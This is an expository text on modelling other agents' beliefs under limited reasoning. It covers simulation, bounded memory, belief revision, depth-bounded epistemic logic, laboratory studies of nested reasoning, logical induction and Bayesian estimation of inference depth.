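- **Commutativity:** if the machine can accept a list of sentences without giving anything up, it can accept them in any order and will end with the same beliefs.

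The proof for Mary goes as follows:

1. By finite basis, some list L gives a new machine exactly Mary's beliefs.
2. Those beliefs include φ₁, …, φₙ. By closure, entering these sentences after L changes nothing.
3. By commutativity, a machine that receives φ₁, …, φₙ first and then L also ends with Mary's beliefs.
4. This machine gives up nothing while it receives L. Everything it believed beforehand, including ψ, is therefore among Mary's beliefs.

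The result covers only positive answers. If the answer is no, Mary may still believe ψ because of something the modeller doesn't know about. A simulation can also show that the modeller ascribed at least one of φ₁, …, φₙ wrongly. If a new machine does not believe all of them after receiving them, then no target believes them all.

Closure excludes many ordinary reasoners. Suppose Ann's machine answers yes to the sentences it has received and anything that follows from them by one use of modus ponens. It has received p, p → q and q → r, where r says that the bus will be late. It answers yes to q and no to r. A modeller who knows that Ann believes q and q → r enters both into an identical machine and asks about r. This machine answers yes, because r is only one step away, so the modeller wrongly ascribes r to Ann. The simulation fails because the modeller entered q as a premise, while Ann's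 machine had to use its one step to derive it.

To satisfy closure while still applying modus ponens to whatever it receives, the machine must follow every chain to the end, for the same reason as in the collapse result. It would then believe the last of two thousand linked conclusions. Kaplan and Schubert's own example of a suitable machine avoids this by splitting a query into parts and answering yes only if each part follows directly from a single stored statement. If it knows that it is snowing, it answers yes to "it is snowing or raining", but it never combines p with p → q, so it would not even believe q. Neither machine is much like a person who easily manages two steps but not two thousand.

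Kaplan and Schubert mention a version of simulation by Andrew Haas that does not need closure. It requires the modeller to know that the target has started trying to decide whether ψ is true, so it is useful for predicting what Ann will believe after someone asks her about the bus, but less useful when nobody has asked.

Simulation also fails for some machines that draw tentative conclusions and later withdraw them, because they cannot satisfy both finite basis and commutativity. In the example of the woman with an essay to write, a modeller who enters only the target's two beliefs about the essay may conclude that the target expects her to study late in the library. But the target may also have heard that the library might close, and have withdrawn that conclusion. The modeller is then wrong because it lacks that premise, even though its rules are right and none of its premises are false.

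### Modellers who differ from their targets

People do not have identical belief machines. If the modeller has a rule that the target lacks, a modeller who relies on simulation will ascribe beliefs that the target does not hold. For instance, Ben may believe that the bus is late whenever the bridge is closed, and learn that the bus is on time. Someone who finds modus tollens easy may expect him to infer that the bridge is open, even if he does not have that rule. If the target has a rule that the modeller lacks, the modeller will miss some of the target's beliefs.

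Differences in reasoning speed cause errors about when the target believes something, as when the front wise man misreads the middle man's silence because the middle man reasons slowly. Kaplan and Schubert's machine has no clock, so their conditions do not cover these errors.

A difference in memory can mislead a modeller who starts from what the target was told. The modeller may have written down all three of Ann's premises, while Ann has forgotten one. Simulation is supposed to start from what she believes now, which the modeller may not know.

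When modeller and target are similar but not identical, Kaplan and Schubert suggest that the modeller simulate the target and accept the results unless there is evidence against them. This is sensible for people, but it no longer guarantees that the ascribed beliefs are right.

### What bounded memory does to ascription

In *Reasoning about Other Agents' Beliefs under Bounded Resources*, Alechina, Logan and colleagues (2009) put the modeller and the target into the same formal model. Every agent has inference rules, a knowledge base of premises it can look up, and a working memory that holds a limited number of sentences. An agent believes only what is in its working memory. The model also limits nesting depth and how many times an agent may consult the others.

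Each action takes one time step:

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Read | Copies a premise from the knowledge base into memory |
| Resolution | Adds a conclusion that follows from two sentences in memory |
| Copy | Requests a sentence from another agent; if the other agent has it, adds "the other agent believes this" |
| Positive introspection | Takes a sentence c in memory and adds "I believe c" |
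| Other's resolution | Takes two sentences that another agent supposedly believes, and adds that the other agent believes their conclusion |
| Other's positive introspection | Takes "B believes c" and adds "B believes that B believes c" |
| Erase | Removes a sentence |
| Idle | Changes nothing |

Resolution derives "C or D" from "A or C" and "not-A or D". Modus ponens is a special case, because p → q means "not p, or q". Alechina and colleagues note that their main argument would work just as well with modus ponens and other familiar rules. They leave out a rule for noticing what one does not believe. With such a rule, Ann could notice that r is not in her memory, conclude that she does not believe r, and then derive r. She would then have contradictory beliefs even though her premises are consistent.

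Other's resolution simulates another agent's reasoning one inference at a time. If the modeller thinks Ann believes p and p → q, it can conclude that she will believe q at the next time step. But Ann might spend that step reading a premise, combining two other sentences or doing nothing. If she does infer q and her memory is full, q will overwrite a sentence that the modeller thinks she still believes. The modeller may then use that sentence to predict her next inference and make another mistake.

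Suppose Ann and her colleague Carl can each hold three sentences at a time. Both start with p, p → q and q → r, both use modus ponens whenever it gives them something new, and neither can look up a premise again. They differ only in what they discard when they need room. Ann discards p first and then q, because she keeps general facts about the bus. Carl discards q → r first.

| Time | Ann's memory | Carl's memory |
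|---|---|---|
| 1 | p, p → q, q → r | p, p → q, q → r |
| 2 | q, p → q, q → r | p, p → q, q |
| 3 and after | r, p → q, q → r | p, p → q, q |

Ann ends up believing that the bus will be late, though she no longer remembers that the bridge is closed. Carl remembers the closure and knows that the bus will take the long route, but he has forgotten the sentence he needs to infer that it will be late. Neither can make any further inferences, so these differences are permanent.

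A modeller that knows Ann's and Carl's premises, their rule and the size of their memories cannot tell which of them believes r. If it assumes that they forget nothing, it will wrongly ascribe all five sentences to each of them, when each holds only three. Waiting doesn't help, because Jago's result about the order of inferences no longer applies once agents forget. The modeller could consult Ann or Carl directly, but only until it reaches its limit on consultations.

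Alechina and Logan show that agents with bounded memory and computational resources may never come to ascribe the right beliefs to one another, however long they reason.

They show that ascription does become correct in the limit if the modeller knows the target's reasoning strategy, meaning the order in which the target draws inferences and decides what to keep. The modeller can represent a strategy as a set of preferences among sentences. Using Ann's preferences, for example, the modeller adds "Ann believes q" and removes "Ann believes p", then adds "Ann believes r" and removes "Ann believes q". Using Carl's, it adds "Carl believes q", removes "Carl believes q → r" and stops.

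The phrase "in the limit" matters because the modeller's own reasoning takes time. If the modeller is busy with something else when Ann reaches r, it may still think she believes only q. It can catch up later because her memory does not change after time 3, but that may be too late for someone who needs to know whether she will leave home early.

The modeller also needs enough memory. In this model, "Ann believes p" takes up one place in the modeller's memory, just as p takes up one in Ann's. A modeller with only three places would need all of them to track Ann's beliefs, leaving no room for her strategy or for its own beliefs about the bus.

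### Recovering beliefs from responses to new information

A modeller can sometimes read a program's strategy from its code, but usually has to infer a person's strategy from what the person says. Nittka and Booth (2008), in *A Method for Reasoning about Other Agents’ Beliefs from Observations*, do this for one strategy, which determines what an agent gives up when new information conflicts with old.

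In one model, the agent being modelled has a core belief that it never abandons and a record of the information it has received. To work out what it believes, the agent starts with the core belief and goes through the record from newest to oldest, adding each entry that is consistent with what it has collected so far and skipping the others. It believes everything that follows logically from the result.

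The modeller observes a series of inputs and, after each one, some of what the target believes and does not believe. The task is to find an initial state, consisting of a core belief and an earlier record, that would produce these responses. If there is one such state, there are infinitely many. Nittka and Booth choose the one with the weakest possible core belief. Their algorithm starts with a tautology as the core, which rules out nothing, and strengthens it only as far as the observations require. It also chooses an earlier record that adds as little as possible to the target's initial beliefs.

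If we ascribe to the target the weakest core belief that fits the observations, we can predict that the target will reject any input that contradicts that belief. The target's real core belief must imply the weakest one, so further observations cannot overturn this prediction.

Other conclusions are less secure. Suppose someone believes that a bridge is closed. A neighbour tells them it is open, and we do not hear the reply. The neighbour then says that the riverside café is open exactly when the bridge is, and the person agrees that either the café is open or the bridge is closed. The algorithm can explain this without a core belief, so it infers that the person accepted the correction and now thinks both the bridge and the café are open. But the person would also have agreed if their core belief were that the bridge is closed. In that case, they would have rejected the correction and would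 now think the café is closed too.

The modeller can test how secure a conclusion is. To check whether the person must have believed the neighbour about the bridge, the modeller assumes the person did not, adds this to the observations, and runs the algorithm again. If the algorithm finds no explanation, the person must have believed the neighbour. Here it finds one, so the conclusion was only a guess.

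Even complete reports of the target's beliefs after every input may not reveal which beliefs are core. A target who accepts p, then q, then r might hold p as a core belief or might be willing to give it up. The modeller cannot tell which until the target receives information that conflicts with p.

Nittka and Booth extend the method to cases where the modeller misses some inputs or does not understand everything the target says. Suppose the target learns p and says something in a language the modeller does not know, then learns q and no longer believes what it said. Under their assumptions, new information removes an old belief only if it conflicts with what the target already believes. The modeller can therefore conclude, without translating the remark, that the target believed not-q before learning q.

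The method assumes that the target is sincere, that the facts do not change during the observations, and that the target always uses the same strategy. It also assumes that the target trusts recent information more than older information, which Nittka and Booth admit is highly debatable. For a bounded target, the most serious assumption is that it believes every logical consequence of what it has accepted.

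Suppose Ann learns p (the bridge is closed), then p → q, then q → r, and says that she has no view on r (the bus will be late). Under the method, she would have to believe r if she accepted all three sentences, so she must have given one up. The weakest core belief that fits is that p, q and r are not all true. Given this core belief, she keeps the two newer sentences and rejects the oldest, which implies that she thinks the bridge is open. If she then says that she still believes all three sentences, the algorithm finds no explanation for her answers, although she may just not have thought about the bus yet.

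## How many layers of belief about belief should a model include?

A model of a person should normally allow for one or two layers of belief about other people's beliefs. In laboratory puzzles, most university students can handle one layer, about half can handle two, and almost none can handle four. A modeller has to set this limit separately from any limit on inference steps, because the person being modelled may reason well about facts but badly about other people's beliefs.

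How deeply an agent can nest beliefs is a separate question from how many inferences it can draw. A program that generates proofs can apply modus ponens two thousand times without representing anybody's beliefs. The sentence "Ben thinks that Carl thinks that Ann thinks the bridge is open" requires no inference, but a listener can easily lose track of who thinks what. Verbrugge (2009), in *Logic and Social Cognition*, therefore treats unlimited nesting and logical omniscience as separate unrealistic assumptions of epistemic logic.

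Nesting depth is the number of belief operators placed one inside another. "Ann believes that Ben believes that the bridge is closed" has depth two. Ann only has to represent "Ben believes that the bridge is closed", which has depth one, so a modeller's ascription is always one level deeper than the thought it ascribes. Psychologists count the levels in the thought itself, so they call Ann's thought about Ben first-order theory of mind and a thought about what Ben believes Carl believes second-order.

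### The muddy children

Three children, Mia, Noah and Olga, can each see whether the others have muddy foreheads but cannot see their own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy and asks whether anyone wants to wash. A child who knows that he or she is muddy steps forward. If nobody does, the father asks again. Unlike the three wise men, the children answer in rounds.

Suppose that Mia and Noah are muddy and Olga is clean. Each child can see at least one muddy face, so nobody steps forward at the first question. Mia can then reason as follows:

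1. Suppose I am clean. Then Noah saw two clean faces.
2. In that case he knew at once that he was the muddy one, and he would have stepped forward.
3. He did not, so I am muddy.

Noah can reason the same way about Mia, so both step forward at the second question. Mia had to represent what Noah knew, which has depth one.

Now suppose that all three are muddy. Nobody steps forward at the first or the second question, and Mia's reasoning is longer:

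1. Suppose I am clean. Then Noah sees mud only on Olga.
2. Noah will think that if he were clean too, Olga would have seen no mud and stepped forward at the first question.
3. She did not, so Noah would have concluded that he was muddy and stepped forward at the second question.
4. He did not, so I am muddy.

This time Mia had to represent what Noah thinks about what Olga knows, which has depth two. Each extra muddy child adds one round and one level:

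| Muddy children | They step forward at | What each muddy child has to represent | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first question | The other children's clean faces | 0 |
| 2 | The second question | What another child knows | 1 |
| 3 | The third question | What another child thinks a third child knows | 2 |
| k | The kth question | A chain of k − 1 other children | k − 1 |

The father's statement matters even when everyone can already see mud. If Mia and Noah are the two muddy children, Mia knows that somebody is muddy. But before her father speaks, she can't rule out that she is clean and Noah sees no mud, so she doesn't know that Noah knows it too. The statement makes the fact common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

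Standard epistemic logic solves the puzzle by removing possible worlds. *Inferentialist Public Announcement Logic* (2024) treats each silence as a public announcement that none of the children knows whether he or she is muddy. With three children, there are eight possible worlds. The father's statement removes the world where all three are clean, the first silence removes the three worlds with one muddy child, and the second silence removes the three with two, leaving only the world where all three are muddy. The children in this model would solve the puzzle just as reliably if there were a hundred of them.

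### Giving each agent a depth

Arthaud and Rinard (2023), in *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic*, limit the children by giving each agent a number, its depth, at every possible world. The rule for knowledge then has a second condition:

> An agent knows φ if and only if φ is true at every accessible world and the agent's depth is at least the nesting depth of φ.

An agent's depth can differ from world to world, so Mia can be unsure how deeply Noah or she herself reasons. The logic also has sentences about depth, such as "if Noah has depth at least one, he knows that Olga knows". By contrast, all agents in Alechina and Logan's model have the same limit on nesting.

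This rule doesn't limit inference steps. If Ann has depth zero, she still knows every consequence of what she knows, as long as the consequence isn't about anyone's knowledge. A modeller who wants both limits has to combine this logic with a method that counts or times inferences.

Public announcements use up depth. For Mia to know ψ after hearing φ, she must have been able to know beforehand that ψ would hold once φ was announced, and the depth of that thought is the depth of φ plus the depth of ψ. Arthaud and Rinard therefore distinguish two cases:

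- An agent whose depth is at least that of the announcement takes it in, and its depth falls by that amount.
- An agent with less depth misses the announcement. It keeps its depth but cannot tell whether the announcement took place.

"No child knows whether he or she is muddy" has depth one. If Mia starts with depth two, she has one level left after the first silence and none after the second, but she needs none to know that she is muddy. If she starts with depth one, she can take in the first silence but not the second.

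Someone who misses an announcement keeps what they knew about the facts, but may become less certain about what other people know. For example, Mia might have been sure that Noah did not know something, but she can no longer be sure because he may have understood an announcement that she missed.

Arthaud and Rinard also try two simpler rules, each with an odd result. Under the first, every announcement lowers everyone's depth, so an agent who cannot follow one ends up with a depth below zero and knows nothing, not even a tautology. They call this amnesia. The second rule changes only the agents who can follow the announcement, and adds no worlds where the announcement did not take place. An agent who missed the announcement can then know what a deeper agent concluded from it, which they call knowledge leakage.

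Two theorems bound the depth the puzzle requires when k children are muddy. Mia can work out that she is muddy if she knows that her own depth is at least k − 1, that another muddy child knows its own depth is at least k − 2, that this child knows that a third child knows its own depth is at least k − 3, and so on (the upper bound). She cannot work it out unless her depth is at least k − 1 and she knows that it is (the lower bound).

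The other children's depths matter because Mia relies on their silence. Suppose all three are muddy and Noah has depth zero. He draws no conclusion from the first silence, so he would not step forward at the second question even if Mia were clean, and she learns nothing when he stays put. In an extended version of the paper, Arthaud and Rinard prove a stronger lower bound that includes conditions on the other children's depths. If Mia overestimates Noah's depth, she may wrongly conclude that she is muddy, just as the front wise man can reach a wrong conclusion by overestimating the middle man's speed.

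### Whether a depth limit makes the modeller's work manageable

Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2018) show in *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* that limiting nesting depth is not enough to keep the modeller's own calculations short.

They study a problem whose inputs are a possible-worlds model of the initial situation, a series of updates, and a question about what someone believes afterwards. Each update lists the events that might have happened and which of them each agent can tell apart. In a well-known test for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and another girl moves it to a box. The update has two events, one where the marble moves and one where it stays, and the question is whether Sally believes the marble is in the basket.

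In general this problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It is still NP-hard with one agent and a nesting depth of one, so even then no algorithm can solve all cases in polynomial time unless P = NP.

The problem becomes tractable if the modeller limits both the number of updates, u, and the number of events in each update, e. Every update can multiply the number of worlds by e, so a model that starts with N worlds can grow to

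> N × eᵘ

With two events per update, three updates make the model at most 8 times larger, while twenty can make it more than a million times larger. Limiting only the number of updates or only the number of events does not help. Van de Pol and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from reasoning about change and isn't specific to reasoning about minds. They think it plausible that people consider only a few events and changes at a time, but say this needs testing.

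In the standard muddy children puzzle, each update has a single event, an announcement that everyone hears, so the model only shrinks. Arthaud and Rinard's version is harder to compute because it also keeps a copy of each world, in which the announcement did not happen, to account for agents who may have missed it. The number of worlds can therefore double with every announcement. Allowing for other agents' limits may thus take more computation than assuming that everyone reasons perfectly.

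These results are about how the work grows in the worst case, so they don't show that deep nesting is easy for people. Van de Pol and colleagues point out that it may be difficult for other reasons, such as limited working memory.

### How deep people go

Economists have turned the muddy children into a laboratory game called "dirty faces". Lin (2025) describes a two-player version in *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information*. Each player sees the other's face and, in every period, waits or claims to have a dirty face. Players earn money for correct claims and lose it for false ones. A player who sees a clean face should claim at once. A player who sees a dirty face should wait one period, then claim in the next if the other player also waited, which takes reasoning of depth one.

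Weber (2001) reported the first such experiment in *Behavior and Learning in the “Dirty Faces” Game*. According to Lin, half of the participants failed at this two-step reasoning, although they were students at Caltech, which selects for skill at such puzzles. But a player who keeps waiting may have understood the puzzle and not trusted the other player to understand it, since the other player's waiting provides no evidence if they choose at random.

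Bayer and Renou (2016) removed this doubt in *Logical Omniscience at the Laboratory* by replacing the other players with computers. Each of their 249 participants, mostly students in Adelaide, wore a virtual red or white hat and played with three computer players. The participants knew that at least one hat was red and that the computers always gave the logically correct answer. In each round they had to say that their hat was red, that it was white, or that they could not possibly know. Someone who sees no red hats can answer immediately, and each red hat they see adds one level of nesting.

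Participants solved 99% of the puzzles at depth zero, 75% at depth one, 44% at depth two and 40% at depth three. They did better when they saw the same puzzles a second time, even in sessions without feedback on their answers.

The small difference between depths two and three suggests that some participants found a method that does not need deeper nesting. The muddy children could also use such a method. After the first silence, Mia can conclude that at least two children are muddy and treat this as a fact that everyone now knows. At the second question, she only has to think that if Noah saw only one muddy face, he would know that he was the other muddy child. That thought has depth one, and she can reason the same way in every later round. Arthaud and Rinard's lower bound does not account for this method, because in their logic each announcement permanently uses up depth.

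Experiments disagree about how well people do when they can rely on the other players. Grehl and Tutić (2015), in *Experimental Evidence on Iterated Reasoning in Games*, also separated people's own limits from their doubts about others. They estimated people's skill to be lower than earlier work had, and found that doubts about the other players explained none of the failures in the dirty faces game.

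A different puzzle makes it possible to test depth four. In *Cutting Cheryl's Birthday cake*, Minculescu (2024) gave students puzzles in which Cheryl lists ten possible birthdays, tells Albert only the month and tells Bernard only the day. In the easiest version Bernard says that he knows the birthday, so the day must be one that appears only once in the list. In the hardest version the dates are:

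- 15 and 18 May
- 14 and 15 June
- 17 and 18 July
- 16 and 17 August
- 16 and 17 September

Bernard tells Albert, "I know that you know that I don't know when Cheryl's birthday is." Albert replies that he did not know at first but now does. The solution goes like this:

1. Only the 14th appears once, so Bernard would know the birthday if it were 14 June.
2. If Albert had heard "June", he could not be sure that Bernard did not know.
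3. Bernard is certain that Albert is sure, so his day cannot be one that appears in June. This rules out both June dates and 15 May.
4. May is now the only month with a single date left, so the birthday is 18 May.

Missing one level of belief makes the puzzle seem to have no solution. Someone who takes Bernard to mean only that Albert knows he doesn't know will rule out June and keep 15 May, which leaves two dates in every remaining month.

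Of the 49 students, 42 finished all eight puzzles, two at each depth. They had pen and paper and chose from thirteen answers, so guessing would be right about 8% of the time. Their results at depths one to three were close to those for the hat puzzles:

| Depth | Hat puzzles solved (Bayer and Renou) | Birthday puzzles solved (Minculescu) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | Not tested |
| 1 | 75% | 82% |
| 2 | 44% | 51% |
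| 3 | 40% | 35% |
| 4 | Not tested | 2% |

At depth four, the students gave two correct answers out of 84, fewer than guessing would produce, which suggests they were making systematic mistakes. Minculescu tested a model in which people shorten a statement they can't follow by dropping "knows that" from the front until two levels remain. The model captured patterns in the answers that neither perfect reasoning nor random choice could explain.

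In both experiments, the more deeply nested puzzles also take more inference steps, so some of the fall in accuracy may come from the length of the reasoning rather than the nesting. The type of task also matters. Van de Pol and colleagues cite three studies in which performance dropped markedly from the fourth level, and one with contrary results. According to Minculescu, people mostly stop at the second order in strategic games.

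People may also reason less deeply than they can. Minculescu asked the same students to pick a number from 1 to 100, with a prize for the one closest to two-thirds of the average. A student who expects the others to choose at random should pick about 33, and one who expects the others to pick 33 should pick about 22. The average choice was 40. The students may still have been able to reason further, since Bayer and Renou observe that in such games someone who understands the game perfectly will still pick a high number if they expect others to.

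### A default for people

The modeller can reasonably assume that an adult facing an unfamiliar problem will reach depth one, is about as likely as not to reach depth two, and cannot reach depth four. Depth three is harder to judge, because a person who has practised or found a shortcut may get the right answer without the nested thought. In the modeller's own notation, these assumptions mean ascribing beliefs of depth two freely and beliefs of depth three with caution.

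The default should be lower for children. Minculescu reports that they begin to distinguish their own beliefs from other people's between the ages of three and five, and start to answer second-order questions correctly between six and nine. At first they may manage this only in simple stories. Almost all the eight- to ten-year-olds in one study passed a second-order test about a story, but many did worse in a game that needed the same depth. Children who fail a second-order question usually give the answer first-order reasoning would produce, so the modeller's best guess is that a child who cannot manage one level will reason at the level below.

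No default number of layers is enough if people have to coordinate and a mistake would be serious. Suppose Ann and Ben will each take the long way round only if the other does, and Ann emails Ben that the bridge is closed. Ben reads the email, but Ann doesn't know that he has. If he replies, he doesn't know that she has read the reply, and each further message leaves the same doubt one level higher. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) gives this as the reason why coordination can still fail when knowledge is shared to any finite depth. It would be safer to tell Ann and Ben together, as the father tells the children.

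## How should a modeller handle uncertainty about what another has worked out?

A modeller who is unsure how far Ann has reasoned should give each possibility a probability and revise these probabilities in light of what she says and does. Ann's own confidence is a separate matter. "Sixty per cent" could mean either of two things:

- Ann thinks there is a 60% chance that the bus will be late.
- The modeller thinks there is a 60% chance that Ann has worked out that the bus will be late, in which case she is certain of it.

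Suppose Ann can buy an 80-cent ticket that pays $1 if the bus is late. In the first case, she will refuse it. In the second, she will buy it if she has worked out the answer, and the modeller thinks there is a 60% chance that she has.

### Ann's own degrees of belief

Ordinary probability theory makes Ann omniscient in much the same way as Hintikka's rule does. The modeller divides a total probability of 1 among Ann's accessible worlds, all of which are possible. A sentence's probability is the total for the worlds where it is true. Equivalent sentences are true at the same worlds, so they have the same probability. If φ entails ψ, then ψ is true wherever φ is, so ψ is at least as probable as φ. A logical truth is true at every possible world, so it has probability 1.

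Making Ann unsure of her premises does not solve the problem. Suppose she is 90% sure of each of p, p → q and q → r. The conclusion r can be false only in worlds where at least one premise is false, and the total probability of those worlds is at most 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3. She must therefore be at least 70% sure of r, that the bus will be late, even if she has never thought about it.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to be unsure what a computer will output. You may not have seen the coin toss that determines its input. Or you may know exactly what the program does, such as checking whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, but not have had time to work out the answer. Probability theory handles the first kind of uncertainty well but doesn't allow the second, because the digit is the same in every possible world.

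Halpern and Pucella show that adding awareness leaves this constraint in place. An awareness set limits which sentences the target believes but does not change the probabilities of the worlds, so equivalent sentences still have equal probabilities. The target may fail to believe that the two probabilities are equal, but cannot believe that they differ. This is reasonable if the numbers are objective chances, but not if they are meant to measure Ann's confidence.

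Impossible worlds do remove the constraint. Ann's two accessible worlds were w₁, where p, q and r are all true, and the impossible world w₂, which contains only her three premises. If w₁ has probability 0.6 and w₂ has 0.4, she is certain of each premise but assigns probability 0.6 to r and 0 to not-r. These two probabilities add up to less than 1 because neither r nor not-r is true at w₂. They could add up to more than 1 if some world with positive probability contained both r and not-r.

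Halpern and Pucella find that the only constraint left on probabilities is that each must lie between 0 and 1. Someone could be 90% sure that it is snowing and cold, but only 10% sure that it is snowing. The modeller can now describe any pattern of confidence, and so cannot use someone's confidence in one claim to predict their confidence in another.

### Hacking's weaker requirement

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a requirement between these extremes. He arrived at it by rethinking the Dutch book argument, a standard defence of the probability axioms. The argument treats a person's probabilities as the prices at which they would buy or sell bets. If those prices break the axioms, a bookmaker can offer a set of bets on which the person loses money in every possible world.

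Suppose Ann is certain of premises that imply the bus will be late, but she hasn't noticed the implication. She would sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the bus is late. A buyer gains 40 cents at every possible world where her premises are true, but as far as Ann can tell, she might keep the 60 cents. Hacking therefore required people to be certain of a logical truth only when they know that it is one. Similarly, a person who is sure of φ need not be sure of ψ until they know that φ implies ψ.

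In the impossible-worlds model, each time Ann notices an implication, the modeller removes the worlds that violate it. When she notices that her premises imply r, the modeller removes w₂, and Ann's probability for r rises from 0.6 to 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues object that proposals of this kind do not specify what the probabilities should be before the person notices the implication. Until then, Ann could give r a probability of 0.6 or 0.01. The modeller also cannot apply the requirement to Ann without already knowing which implications she has noticed.

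### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues address the first difficulty by considering how probabilities should change over time. They imagine a reasoner who assigns probabilities to logical sentences every day, while a slow deductive process, such as a community of mathematicians publishing machine-checked proofs, adds to a list of theorems. Each probability acts as the market price of a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.

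The market has traders, which are strategies for buying and selling shares:

1. Each day, a trader chooses how many shares to buy or sell, based on the prices up to that day.
2. The time it takes to choose may grow only polynomially with the number of the day. This makes the trader efficiently computable.
3. The trader's total holdings have a value at every world that fits the theorems published so far and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not".
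4. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed loss but can rise without limit.

A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficiently computable trader can exploit. Suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the theorem appears on the list on day t, the trader has risked at most t × 50 cents, and it then gains 50 cents a day forever. This reasoner is therefore not a logical inductor.

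The test is less strict than the Dutch book argument. A logical inductor may lose money to a trader who knows more logic, as Ann did on her ticket, provided no efficiently computable strategy can keep winning without limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this standard. Every trader has some prices at which it would not trade. The algorithm combines more and more traders into one and sets each day's prices so that the combined trader cannot exploit them. This works only if traders adjust their orders gradually as prices change. Otherwise, a sentence that means "my price is below 50 cents" would have no stable price, because a trader could buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other.

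Logical inductors have several useful properties:

- **Convergence:** the price of each sentence settles down. If it kept rising and falling, a trader could profit for ever by buying low and selling high.
- **Coherence in the limit:** the price of every theorem approaches 1, the price of every refutable sentence approaches 0, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability.
- **Learning ahead of proof:** if a fast program can generate a series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, however long its proof takes to find.
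- **Use of frequencies:** if no fast method can predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof that it does. Running the program proves this for any particular input, but may take years. A logical inductor learns the pattern from earlier inputs and assigns high probability to it holding for later ones long before anyone has run the program on them.

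The second property brings back logical omniscience, but only after infinite time. The modeller can't use any of these properties to work out what a particular target believes today. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if you change its prices on any finite number of days. For instance, you could set the price of every sentence to zero on day 23. A modeller on day 23 therefore can't infer anything about the target's current beliefs just from knowing that it is a logical inductor.

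Garrabrant and colleagues also admit that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently, that its guarantees may not take effect for a very long time, and that it does not select which questions to work on. Whether Ann leaves home early depends on whether she thinks about the bus this morning, so the modeller needs evidence about Ann herself.

### Estimating Ann's depth from her answers

Suppose the modeller knows Ann's premises and rules but not her depth, the number of inference steps she can take. The modeller thinks her depth is equally likely to be 1, 3 or 5. When asked about a conclusion, Ann says "yes" with probability 0.9 if she can reach it within her depth and 0.1 if she can't, which allows for lapses and lucky guesses. Her only other answer is "don't know".

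The modeller asks about a conclusion four steps away, and Ann says "don't know". The modeller then asks about one two steps away, and she says "yes". By Bayes' theorem, the new probability of each depth is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the probability of each answer at that depth. The old probabilities are equal here, so they cancel out:

| Depth | Probability of "don't know" at four steps | Probability of "yes" at two steps | Product | New probability of this depth |
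|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The last column divides each product by their sum, 0.99. Ann's depth is probably 3, but the modeller should keep the other possibilities in mind when predicting her next answer. For a new conclusion three steps away, the chance of a "yes" is

> 0.09 × 0.1 + 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.09 × 0.9 ≈ 0.83

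For a new conclusion four steps away, it is about 0.17. A modeller who simply assumed a depth of 3 would put it at 0.1.

These probabilities also help the modeller decide what to do. Suppose that telling Ann the three-step conclusion takes a minute, and that she would lose half an hour if she missed it. If the modeller says nothing, she has a 17% chance of missing it, so she would lose about five minutes on average. The modeller should tell her, even though she will probably work it out.

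Some questions reveal more than others. One can measure a question's value by its expected information gain:

> expected information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer

A question about a six-step conclusion has no value here, because Ann will probably say "don't know" at any of the three depths. At the start, the two-step and four-step questions are each worth about 0.48 bits, out of a total uncertainty of 1.58 bits. After the first "don't know", depth 5 is unlikely. Another four-step question is then worth only 0.12 bits, while the two-step question, which separates depth 1 from depth 3, is worth 0.53.

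The result depends on how often Ann says "yes" without having worked out the answer, perhaps because buses are usually late or because she likes to be agreeable. If she says "yes" half the time when she can't work out the answer, the same two answers give probabilities of 0.32, 0.57 and 0.11, and the chance that she can take only one step more than triples.

The calculation also assumes that asking one question does not affect the answer to the next. This is probably false if both conclusions belong to the same chain. Once Ann has answered the two-step question, she may remember her conclusion, which leaves the four-step one only two steps away. Asking the harder question first doesn't avoid the problem, because she may work out part of the chain while trying to answer. Asking about unrelated subjects is safer.

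Ann may also answer "don't know" because she has forgotten a premise or lacks a rule. The modeller can include these possibilities alongside the three depths and test them directly, for example by asking her whether the bridge is closed.

### Estimating depth from behaviour

Modellers often have to rely on what people do, because they cannot set them a series of logic questions. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, gave a general method for this. They assume that a person runs some search procedure and stops after a certain number of steps, the inference budget β. The modeller does not know β, so the probability of an action is an average over its possible values:

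> P(action) = sum over β of P(β) × P(action, given the person's goals and β)

The modeller then looks for the goals and the distribution of budgets that make the observed actions most likely. This is practical for search procedures that improve their answer step by step and can stop at any time, because a single run of 20 steps also shows what the person would have done after any smaller number of steps.

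The usual alternative is the Boltzmann model, in which people choose somewhat randomly but favour better actions. The probability of an action depends on how good it is but not on how hard that is to see. In chess, an immediate checkmate and a forced mate in five moves both win. If the modeller counts only the result, the Boltzmann model predicts that a weak player is equally likely to find either one.

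Jacob and colleagues tested their method on three tasks. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted the agent's next action or, in the colour game, the colour that the speaker meant:

| Task | What the budget measures | Inference budgets | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated agents in mazes | Moves of look-ahead | 44% | 20% |
| People describing colours | Rounds of reasoning about the listener | 84.0% | 83.9% |
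| People playing chess | Size of the search | 44.2% | 43.8% |

The alternative is a Boltzmann model for the first two tasks and, for chess, a model that varies how much players rely on search instead of their first instinct.

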